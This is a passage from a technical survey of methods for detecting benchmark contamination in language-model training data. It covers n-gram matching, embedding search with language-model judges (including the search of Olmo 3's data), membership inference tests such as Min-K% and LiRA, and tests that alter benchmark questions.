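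Developers can reduce false alarms by filtering out boilerplate, as the *MixtureVitae* team does, or by requiring a longer match, as the *K2-Horizon* developers did when they raised n from a default of 5 to 8 for questions. But requiring a longer match also makes detection easier to evade. Yang and colleagues reworded a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, keeping every number and step, and a 10-gram search missed it because the two versions share no more than four consecutive words. They also point out that adding an unused instruction to code can break up a match without changing what the program does.

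### Text that survives its own removal

Researchers also use n-grams to define membership in a corpus. Under a common definition, a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with a training document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this definition by training models from scratch, then deleting text from the data and training again.

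The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of its training documents and recorded every time it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained new models on the remaining text. The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

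Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a random selection of these surviving sequences, and for each one they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. When they instead deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a recorded sequence, the share of sequences that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular text. They found no case of what they call creative generalization.

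Membership depends on the choice of n. With n set to 50, a text counts as absent even if the corpus contains a copy with one word changed. With n set to 5, most ordinary prose counts as present, because almost any paragraph has a five-token phrase that occurs elsewhere. Liu and colleagues doubt that any single value works. They also showed that a developer could deliberately evade the definition by finetuning models on altered fragments until they reproduced a chosen text that shared no n-gram with the fragments.

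Each retrained model here is in effect a reference model for the deleted sequences, but the exact filter left near-copies of many of them in its training data. A researcher who trusted that filter would have credited the model with predicting text that it had in effect been trained on.

### The copies it should have caught

String search is still the right tool for finding exact duplicates, which developers sometimes miss. While looking for paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The copies covered at least 49.5% of the 1,000 puzzles in the test set, and 70% or more of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. A puzzle is long enough to contain many 13-grams, so even a crude search of this data against ZebraLogic would have found the copies. Olmo 3's pipeline did include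 a 13-gram search, which suggests that nobody ran it on this combination of dataset and benchmark. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

The effect on the published score is less clear. Olmo 3's developers reported 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the second stage's data and attribute its 10-point rise to better reasoning. They think the copies probably caused the third stage's 4.5-point rise. That is plausible, but the third stage also included other training, and nobody has repeated it without the copies.

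### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues also compiled what the developers of nine models and model families had disclosed about decontamination. Every method the developers named compares strings, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check, and it gives no details.

Anthropic explained its filtering more fully than most developers in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing published at release. The company removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, and documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-grams with a test. It also removed documents containing canary strings, random markers that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Staff then searched the data by hand.

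Rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, stayed in the corpus anyway, along with official solutions and model-written answers. Anthropic noticed this after Claude reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 on one question, set out to add the numerator and denominator, and wrote 237, which is the correct answer but not their sum. The card presents this as a sign of memorization. The transcript alone is weaker evidence of that than it looks, and weaker than the rephrased questions in the corpus. One line earlier, Claude had the correct numerator, 27,904, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, whose numerator and denominator add up to 237.

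Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic referred readers back to this description. It reported a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warned that contamination may have inflated it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on decontamination. It lists deduplication and classification among the methods used to filter the training data, but gives no thresholds.

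Some developers of open models have used more than string matching. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined n-gram overlap with embeddings and used a language model to check each suspicious pair. The developers removed 20,671 training samples that matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks they checked.

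## Embedding search and language-model judges

Some researchers search by meaning to find test items whose wording has changed. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage method called the LLM decontaminator. It first uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each test item. A language model then judges whether each of those training items is a version of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues later used the same approach to search Olmo 3's training data.

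### How the search works

All the embeddings from one model contain the same number of values, so a program can treat them as vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

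The program uses embeddings to compare each test item with every training item and keeps the k closest. A strong model such as GPT-4 then examines the k pairs one by one, as LMSYS's blog post *Catch me if you can!* describes. The embeddings make this practical by limiting the judge to k pairs per test item. The Olmo 3 search compared each test item with about 350 million texts, so without embeddings a judge would have had to read about 90 billion pairs for the 257 MBPP tasks alone.

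Even with k set to 1, Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. They found another 26 rewordings in a 2.4 GB sample of StarCoder-Data, a collection of public code. According to LMSYS, StarCoder-Data's developers had already removed files that contained HumanEval's descriptions or solutions.

### Why no similarity threshold works alone

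A developer could skip the judge and delete every training item above a certain similarity threshold, but the right threshold depends on the subject. In MMLU, different questions about abstract algebra resemble one another so closely that a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated pairs. A threshold of 0.8 would avoid this but miss reworded questions in sociology. Yang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in their tests, depending on the benchmark and the embedding model.

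Spiesberger and colleagues plotted the share of true duplicates against similarity for 128,408 pairs. Below about 0.35, less than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off at 0.8 would therefore flag 15 to 40 false matches in every 100, and it would miss every duplicate with a lower score. (The number of pairs is almost exactly 500 for each MBPP task, so the curve probably describes that benchmark and not CodeForces.)

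Of the four small functions in the first section, D would probably lie very close to A in embedding space, and a similarity threshold low enough to catch C, the Rust translation, might well catch D too. A judge that compares the tasks can tell squares of even numbers from cubes of odd ones, so it should accept B and C as matches for A and reject D.

### Translated text

Yang and colleagues tested several checks on three MMLU subjects, using 100 random pairs and 100 matched pairs, each containing an original question and its reworded or translated version. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged pairs that are matched with the share of matched pairs that the check flags. A perfect check scores 1, and one that flags every pair scores 0.67.

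| Check | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese | US history, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-gram search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.805 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

Ordinary embeddings failed on Chinese translations, while a multilingual model did well. The multilingual model's score of 0.111 on English paraphrases in history is hard to explain, because a paraphrase in the same language should be easier to match than a translation. CodeLlama embeddings had similar trouble with programming languages, scoring 0.903 on reworded Python solutions but only 0.438 on C versions, compared with 0.974 for the LLM decontaminator.

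This test is easier than a real search because it supplied the pairs. In a real corpus, a translation that the embedding search ranks below the top k is never passed to the judge. If the search retrieves 80% of the duplicates and the judge recognizes 70% of those, the method finds 56% of all duplicates.

Multilingual embeddings vary widely in how well they retrieve text across languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared five models on three document collections. The best model placed the relevant document among its top 100 results for 83–98% of queries, and the worst did so for only 1–4%. A search for shared words found almost nothing when neither language was English. Arabic queries for Russian documents were consistently the hardest of the language pairs examined closely. The collections held only 7,000 to 26,000 documents, and ranking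 in the top 100 is much harder among hundreds of millions.

Embeddings also tend to favour text in the language of the query. In one example from *SHIFT* (2026), by Jang, Hong and colleagues, the collection held the right passage in fourteen languages, but ten of the top fourteen results for an English query were irrelevant English passages. They tested six models, including a smaller NVIDIA model than the one Spiesberger and colleagues used on Olmo 3. On one collection, this smaller model's top 20 results included 67% of the versions of the right passage in other languages when the query was in English, and 42% when it was in Vietnamese.

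Jang and colleagues correct for this bias by averaging the difference between the embeddings of many texts and their translations, then subtracting that average from every embedding in the translated language. For Chinese queries, this raised one model's figure from 20% to 80%. For English queries, it raised the NVIDIA model's figure only from 67% to 68%.

Searching each language separately may be a simpler remedy. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) traces most failures in Arabic–English search to ranking documents in both languages in a single list. An evaluator could keep the 100 closest matches in each language, so that English near-misses don't displace a Chinese translation. Finding translations matters more now that developers translate training data in bulk, as with the trillion-token corpus described in *MultiSynt/MT*.

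### The search of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues randomly sampled 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, keeping each source's share the same. They embedded this sample and all the data from three later stages of training, about 260 GB of text in total, in about two days on eight H100 chips. Their embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was a sensible choice for finding translations. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) describes it as built for multilingual use and reports that it led a multilingual leaderboard in October 2025.

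For each test item, the researchers took 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, either the closest matches or a random sample from the closest 0.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged each pair of test item and candidate, giving a verdict, a type of match, a confidence score and an explanation.

For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether both texts set the same programming task. A harder training task also counted as a match if solving it would trivially solve the test task. For CodeForces, the judge had to strip away the story, identify the key insight and compare the problems. A shared trick could count as a match, but a shared standard technique, such as dynamic programming, was not enough by itself. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked whether the training problem in each accepted pair gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem.

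Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among its top 100 matches, and for 90% of the tasks the closest match was a duplicate. Of the 468 CodeForces problems, 75.9% had a duplicate in the top 100, but the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4%. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, where the highest similarity was about 0.4.

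About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates from the closest 0.1% were duplicates. Multiplying the two percentages gives the rate of 4 in 10,000 that the researchers used in their finetuning experiments. At that rate, 350 million texts would contain 140,000 duplicates of each task, yet an appendix gives the number as "tens to one hundred". The smaller figure probably counts only the pairs given to the judge. The estimate of 140,000 is also doubtful, because the sample gave a small finetuning dataset the same weight as the huge web collection.

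### Errors in both directions

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent. It did worse on "subset" pairs, in which the test problem is a special case or a component of the training problem. It missed 30.4% of these for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs in any non-duplicate category. The samples were small, however. The 30.4% is 7 of 23 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

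Spiesberger and colleagues call their totals lower bounds, partly because of these misses. They also searched only 1% of the pretraining data and gave the judge at most 500 candidates per test item. Deeper searches kept finding new CodeForces duplicates, so searching beyond the top 100 would very likely find more.

False matches, by contrast, raise the estimates, and could raise the CodeForces figure by a lot. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.3% of unrelated pairs, checking 500 candidates per problem will make about 78% of problems without a real duplicate appear to have one. The first judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs labelled "related" or "unrelated", but 46 pairs are too few to rule out a 0.3% error rate. The second judge should remove many false matches, though the published error rates cover only the first. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because chance errors can't explain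 a judge accepting 40% of the candidates.

Even a correct match doesn't show that the duplicate affected the model. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that models of up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget test items they had seen 144 times. This happened when the training data exceeded five times the amount that the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for a model's size.

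### Contamination or education

The broad definition of a duplicate also raises the totals, because most of the confirmed CodeForces pairs share only an algorithm. Counting only near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations would leave about 312 of the 1,150 pairs. At most 67% of the problems would then have a duplicate, if each pair belonged to a different problem, and the true share would probably be well below that.

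The instructions Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judges are looser in places than their definition of a semantic duplicate, since a problem could also count as a duplicate if it supplied an important insight. Two published examples show how hard it is to apply either standard consistently.

The pipeline accepts as duplicates the pair from the first section in which a problem about 0s and 1s becomes a standard exercise in finding the largest sum. It labels another pair only "related", although the training answer also solves the test problem in all but the smallest cases. The test problem asks for the fewest colours needed for numbered points, where two points must differ in colour if the XOR of their numbers (a bit-by-bit comparison) is prime. In the training problem, two points must differ if the ordinary difference between their numbers is prime. The training answer colours each point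 by its remainder after division by 4, which works because no prime is a multiple of 4.

A better criterion is how widely the lesson applies. The method for finding the largest sum appears in ordinary programming courses and helps with many problems, so learning it looks like education. The colouring trick helps with very few other problems, so a training item that teaches it is closer to a leaked answer. By this criterion, the two labels should be swapped.

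A training item derived from a test problem is leakage even if its wording is new. One finetuning prompt keeps a CodeForces problem's two players, its cakes and its exact input limits, so a person or a model almost certainly derived it from the test problem. But the accompanying solution is wrong. The program doesn't count the first cake that Alice eats, so it returns 0 instead of 1 when there is only one cake. The judge correctly matched the tasks, but this example may do little to teach a model the answer.

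Problems that differ only in their numbers are harder to classify. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training question that matches a test question about family members' ages except for the names and numbers. They suspect that such examples lead models to memorize a solution pattern, but leave open whether this counts as contamination.

How much a duplicate matters also depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Any large collection of programming lessons will cover exercises like MBPP's, such as finding the elements that two lists share, so duplicates of every task don't undermine the claim that a model can write simple Python. In CodeForces problems, finding the algorithm is a large part of the challenge, so a training item that gives the algorithm for a problem removes much of what the test should measure.

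### Who can run the search

Computing power is not the main obstacle for a large developer. Searching all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 100 times as long as searching the 1% sample, or roughly 200 days on the same eight chips, but the work is easy to divide among more chips. Judging more pairs could also require less computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models on the judge's labels, and in tests the models found 84% of the CodeForces duplicates and 89% of the MBPP duplicates. However, the smaller models reproduce the larger judge's mistakes, and duplicates made up a quarter of the test pairs, a far higher share than in a real search of CodeForces candidates.

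The results for Olmo 3 may not apply to commercial models. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates, because they are often larger and because developers now deliberately reword training text to produce more of it. Outsiders can't test this prediction with the same method unless a developer gives them the data.

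## Membership inference

Evaluators who can't search a model's training corpus can use membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in the corpus. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to make the next token of each training text more probable, so the model tends to give higher probabilities to text from its corpus than to similar text from elsewhere. Most membership inference tests rely on this difference. They require access to the model's probabilities, so evaluators can't use them on most of the strongest commercial models.

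### Turning probabilities into a score

The simplest test uses the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities:

L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here x is a text of N tokens, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if every token has a probability of 0.1. A low loss counts as evidence that the text was in the corpus.

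Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Any competent model would give function A from the first section a low loss, while a page of rare chemical names could get a high loss even if it was in the corpus. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes several corrections for this. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text usually compresses well. Another compares the loss with that of slightly altered copies of the text.

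A third correction subtracts the loss under a second model, L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref), so that a text counts as suspicious only if the tested model M predicts it better than M_ref does. Ideally, M_ref was not trained on x. Duan and colleagues had to use other published models, and most of those they tried gave poor results. They point out that separately collected web corpora naturally overlap. This overlap is a worse problem for a famous program, because almost any published model has probably been trained on its source code too, and the subtraction then removes the effect the evaluator is looking for.

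Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed a test called Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They assume that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a text from the training corpus contains fewer. The test averages the log probabilities of the least probable k% of tokens. A higher average is evidence of membership. In their trials, k = 20 worked best.

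Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined this by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position:

s(xₜ) = (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

μₜ is the mean log probability of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σₜ is the standard deviation with the same weights. The final score is the average of s over the k% of tokens where s is lowest.

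Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens and gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the model's first choice, and s is 2. If one other token takes nearly all of the 0.8, s is about −2. Under Min-K%, the actual token gets the same score in both cases. The refinement rests on a mathematical argument that training tends to put training examples at local peaks of probability, where changing any one part makes the whole less probable. The argument covers continuous data such as images, and the researchers extend it to tokens by analogy.

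### Measuring how well a test works

To evaluate a test, researchers need texts they know were in the corpus (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose four members score 9, 6, 5 and 3, and four non-members score 8, 4, 2 and 1. The member has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect test reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

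AUROC is an average over all thresholds, but an evaluator who wants to accuse a developer has to pick one. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of members that do. In the example, an evaluator who can't accept any false accusations must set the threshold above 8, and then finds only one of the four members. If the highest non-member had scored 10 instead of 8, the AUROC would have fallen only slightly, to 0.69, but the evaluator would have found no members. Researchers therefore often report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1% of the members.

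### Paraphrased and translated exposure

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, measured how well membership inference works when a model has seen only a paraphrase. They finetuned LLaMA 3.2 3B for three epochs on texts from five collections, either in the original wording or in paraphrases by other language models, and then ran the tests on the originals. In another version, they also removed names, numbers, dates and document structure. The table gives the range across the five collections.

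| Measure | Original wording | Paraphrases | Paraphrases without facts or structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, average of eight tests | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.52–0.55 |
| AUROC, second-model test | 0.84–0.92 | 0.67–0.75 | 0.57–0.63 |
| True positives at 1% false positives, second-model test | 12–20% | 3–8% | 1–6% |

Paraphrasing weakened every test on models finetuned by training only a small set of added weights, but it did not remove the signal. When the researchers trained all the weights, AUROC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after paraphrasing. The paraphrases kept headings, citations, code, names and numbers word for word, which probably accounts for part of the remaining signal.

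Ertan and colleagues argue that the tests fail even though the models still have the knowledge, but their evidence is thin. Language models graded the answers, and the average score was 47.8 without finetuning, 49.5 after finetuning on the originals and 52.8 after finetuning on the paraphrases. Because finetuning on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points, this measure can't show much about what the models learned from the paraphrases.

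Without changing the model, Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in texts from the training corpus with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members, the loss test flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The second-model test flagged 4.0% and 8.2%, respectively. The altered texts therefore looked less like training data than texts the model had never seen, probably because the substitutes fit their sentences less naturally than the original words.

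Translation removes nearly all of the wording that the training data shares with the test. Abbas and colleagues trained four models on Arabic versions of test questions, then ran Min-K%++ on the English questions. On MMLU, the AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every model and every level of exposure, although the same training had raised the models' scores on the English test. On XQuAD, it was between 0.43 and 0.56.

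An AUROC of 0.33 means the non-member had the higher score in two thirds of member/non-member pairs. With one exception, the MMLU results barely changed between repeated runs, so they are not random scatter around 0.5. The two groups of questions must differ in some way that affects the score. Abbas and colleagues did not test a model without Arabic exposure, so it is unknown whether the difference existed before that exposure. They treat the low values as a failure to separate the groups and do not suggest that an evaluator could reverse the test.

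Membership inference fails on translated data because training on an Arabic question raises the probability of particular Arabic tokens after other Arabic tokens. Little carries over to English except the content, including the answer, which is a tiny part of the text. Suppose an English question has 100 tokens, the last of them the letter of the correct option, and training raises the probability of that letter from 0.25 to 0.9. The model has gone from guessing to near certainty, but the average loss over the question falls by only 0.013. The Min-K% score doesn't change unless the letter was among the 20 least probable tokens. Those are typically unusual words and names, whose probabilities depend heavily on the exact wording around them.

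The test is technically right to classify the English questions as non-members, because the models were not trained on them. An evaluator who suspected Arabic exposure could run the test on an Arabic version, but would need a translation close to the one in the corpus. Some researchers want tests that tolerate rewording. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, lists a "semantic" test by Mozaffari and Marathe. Ertan and colleagues suggest combining the scores of many paraphrases of the suspect text. This would help most if some of the paraphrases shared phrases with the training version, so to detect a translation, the evaluator would have to include paraphrases in the language of that translation.

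Finding the original text to test is easier for software. If someone suspects that a model wrote a Rust program by translating a C program, the C source is usually available, and the evaluator can test whether it was in the training data.

### Old texts and new texts

Shi and colleagues found that, across five models, Min-K% detected ChatGPT's paraphrases of Wikipedia articles almost as well as the originals, with AUROC values no more than 0.02 lower. This seems to contradict the points above, but the members in their benchmark, WikiMIA, were articles from before 2017, and the non-members were about events after January 1, 2023. The test may therefore have been detecting the age of an article's subject, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

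Duan and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap using the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and has a held-out test set from the same sources. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the second-model test had an AUROC of 0.579 on Wikipedia when members and non-members came from the same period. The AUROC rose to 0.796 when the researchers replaced the non-members with articles created in or after August 2023. The model and the members were the same, but the newer articles had less in common with the corpus. On average, 14% of their 7-grams occurred in it, compared with more than 30% for non-members from the same period as the members.

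The same weakness affects what Shi and colleagues concluded about GPT-3, a commercial model. They set a threshold using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated these with an AUROC of 0.88. They then applied the threshold to 100 copyrighted books, and in nearly 90% of the books it flagged more than half of the excerpts. GPT-3 may well have trained on those books, but a threshold that separates famous old books from new ones would flag many old books even if the model had not trained on them.

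Researchers can check for this problem with a classifier that looks only at the words in each text and never queries the model. If the classifier can tell members from non-members, the groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. On the collections that Ertan and colleagues used, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so their results don't have this problem.

### Results without a date gap

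Duan and colleagues found that when the two groups came from the same period, none of the five tests exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 except on code from GitHub. Newer tests give similar results. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUROCs for Min-K%++ of at most 0.60 on Wikipedia, 0.55 on medical papers and 0.54 on general web pages, but up to 0.82 on GitHub.

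The exception for code is surprising because, on average, 77% of the 7-grams in the GitHub non-members also occurred somewhere in the training data, which should make members and non-members harder to tell apart. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUROC of the compression test on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908. So the score partly measures how closely a text resembles the training data as a whole, and a non-member file in a popular style can look like a member.

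Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to how developers train language models. The corpus is enormous, and the model usually trains on it only about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. But these tests are also crude, and better ones might detect more of the training data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined that possibility by training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used a test called LiRA. For each experiment they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that any given text was in the data of about half the models. This shows how the loss on that text varies with and without exposure to it. LiRA then asks which group the tested model resembles more:

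Λ(x) = p(loss on x | trained with x) / p(loss on x | trained without x)

A ratio well above 1 is evidence of membership. Because each text has its own comparison, being easy to predict is no longer enough to make a text look like training data.

Even this test reached an AUROC of at most 0.699 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. That was for a model with 85 million parameters, and on the largest model it was only 0.553. AUROC showed no clear trend with model size, so these results are a poor basis for predictions about much larger models. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved AUROC by just 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much.

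Repetition had a larger effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Popular source code is copied across many public repositories, so a model may be trained on it many times even in one pass, unless the developers remove duplicates. Membership tests are probably more reliable for such code than for an average web page.

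### Why a positive result isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise an objection that better tests would not remove. To accuse a developer of training on a text x, an evaluator has to show that the test would rarely flag x if the model had been trained on everything except x. Measuring that false positive rate directly would mean retraining the model without x, preferably many times. Outsiders don't know a commercial model's full corpus or training procedure, and the cost would be prohibitive anyway.

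Evaluators therefore compare x with texts they know the model never saw. Texts from after the model's training cutoff reintroduce the difference in dates. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the stated cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected the source in question long before it.

Another approach tests a whole dataset at once, which can turn a weak signal into a strong one. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.55 means that the average scores of members and non-members differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. That gap is too small to judge a single text by, but with 1,000 independent texts in each group, it would be about four times its standard error, far more than chance would normally produce. Pooling magnifies any other difference between the groups just as effectively, so the choice of comparison texts matters even more.

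Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts for the comparison, since these can't have been in the model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that drafts may be less polished, and that publishing a text changes the rest of the corpus. They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model that hadn't trained on the books would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A test comparing the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

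The same argument applies to well-known software. Manuals, forum answers, bug reports and lecture notes repeat the function names in the GCC compiler and explain how its parts work. A model trained on all of these but not on GCC's source would probably still predict that source better than the source of an equally good compiler that nobody had written about. Suitable comparison texts are also scarce, because open projects usually publish their drafts too.

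Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. An owner can hide a random identifier in the text before publishing it, then rank it against the other identifiers that could have been chosen, by the probability the model assigns to each. If the real one is among the k most probable out of n, the false positive rate is at most k/n, so for the top 10 of 1,000 it is at most 1%. Random watermarks in the wording work on a similar principle. Reproducing a long, unpredictable passage is also good evidence, and an evaluator can test for it with recall prompts. But most existing programs contain no such identifier, and if the corpus holds only a translation of a program, the translation may have removed both the identifier and the original wording.

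### What membership would establish

Legal disputes over training data have not always needed these tests. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over the use of books for training, relied on documents and the company's admissions. There is usually even less dispute about famous open-source programs. For example, nobody seriously argues that a leading coding model has never seen the source code of GCC or LLVM.

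A positive test on GCC would therefore add little to the debate over the compiler Claude wrote, because it would not show whether Claude drew on GCC's code for a particular component, on a textbook's description of the same technique, or on neither. Even a strong signal in a model's probabilities is a poor guide to whether the model can reproduce a text, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA detected training examples and how easily those examples could be extracted.

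Membership is more often in doubt for obscure material, such as a private test set or a little-known repository. A positive result would be informative for such material, but a model has typically seen it once at most, which is when membership tests are least reliable.

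## Tests on the model's behaviour: altered questions, recall and unseen tasks

Evaluators who see only a model's answers can't search its training corpus or use likelihood scores. They can still alter the questions in a test, ask the model to recite the originals, or set tasks created after the developers collected the training data.

### Altered multiple-choice questions

Yao and colleagues, who trained two models on translated test sets, also looked for a way to detect that training. They replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions, then shuffled the options. A question about the capital of Australia might have the options Canberra, photosynthesis, 1789 and a covalent bond. A model that understands the question should do better on this version, because most of the wrong options no longer make sense. A model that has only memorized which answers are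 correct will recognize all four options as correct answers and have little basis for choosing.

The table gives some of the results for LLaMA3-8B, as accuracy in percent.

| Test items in training | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | MathQA, original | MathQA, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 63.8 | 90.1 | 42.0 | 55.6 |
| English | 98.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 52.7 | 86.6 | 90.8 |
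| French | 79.2 | 36.5 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| German | 65.3 | 29.5 | 88.2 | 90.9 |

On MMLU, the original model gained 26 points from the easier options, while all seven models trained on translations lost between 9 and 43. The size of these losses is hard to interpret because training on German had raised the MMLU score by only about 1 point, yet that model lost 36 points on the altered version. Since its score was barely inflated, much of the loss may be general damage from 36 passes over a single test set. A model trained equally long on unrelated questions would have been a useful comparison.

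On MathQA, by contrast, the model trained on French scored 95.1% on the original questions, so it could not have matched the original model's gain of 13.6 points. A model that scored as high without having seen the test questions would have looked just as suspicious. Yao and colleagues explain the weak result differently. They suggest that most MathQA options are numbers, and that a model can't easily remember which numbers were correct without the questions.

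They also tried the test on twelve published models and suspected Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, of contamination on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 scored 23.8% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had not benefited from memorized answers. More likely, it couldn't handle the question format.

### The same question in three languages

Abbas and colleagues, who trained four models on Arabic test items, asked MMLU questions in English, Arabic and French and measured how often a model chose the same option in all three languages. A model that guesses would do this about 0.06 of the time (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), because its second and third answers each have a one-in-four chance of matching the first.

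As a second test, for memorized answer positions, the researchers shuffled the options and measured how often the model chose the correct answer's old position. The expected rate is 0.25 whether the model guesses or answers correctly, because shuffling leaves the correct answer in its old position a quarter of the time. The rate stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 at every level of Arabic exposure, showing no sign of memorized positions. Agreement between languages changed much more, as the table shows.

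| Model | 0% exposure | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.176 | 0.380 | 0.526 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.090 | 0.574 | 0.799 | 0.490 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.274 | 0.426 | 0.723 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.239 | 0.283 | 0.310 | 0.305 |

Agreement across languages does not prove exposure, even when it rises as much as Qwen's did, from 0.090 to 0.799. A perfect model would give the correct answer in every language and so score 1 without having seen any test items. The measure also counts agreement on wrong answers. At full exposure, Gemma's answers agreed on 85% of questions, but it answered only 28% of the English test correctly, so most of this agreement must have been on wrong options. A model that always chose option A would score 1 on agreement and about 0.25 on the second measure. Gemma scored 0.851 and 0.240, so the finetuning may only have biased it towards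 one option letter.

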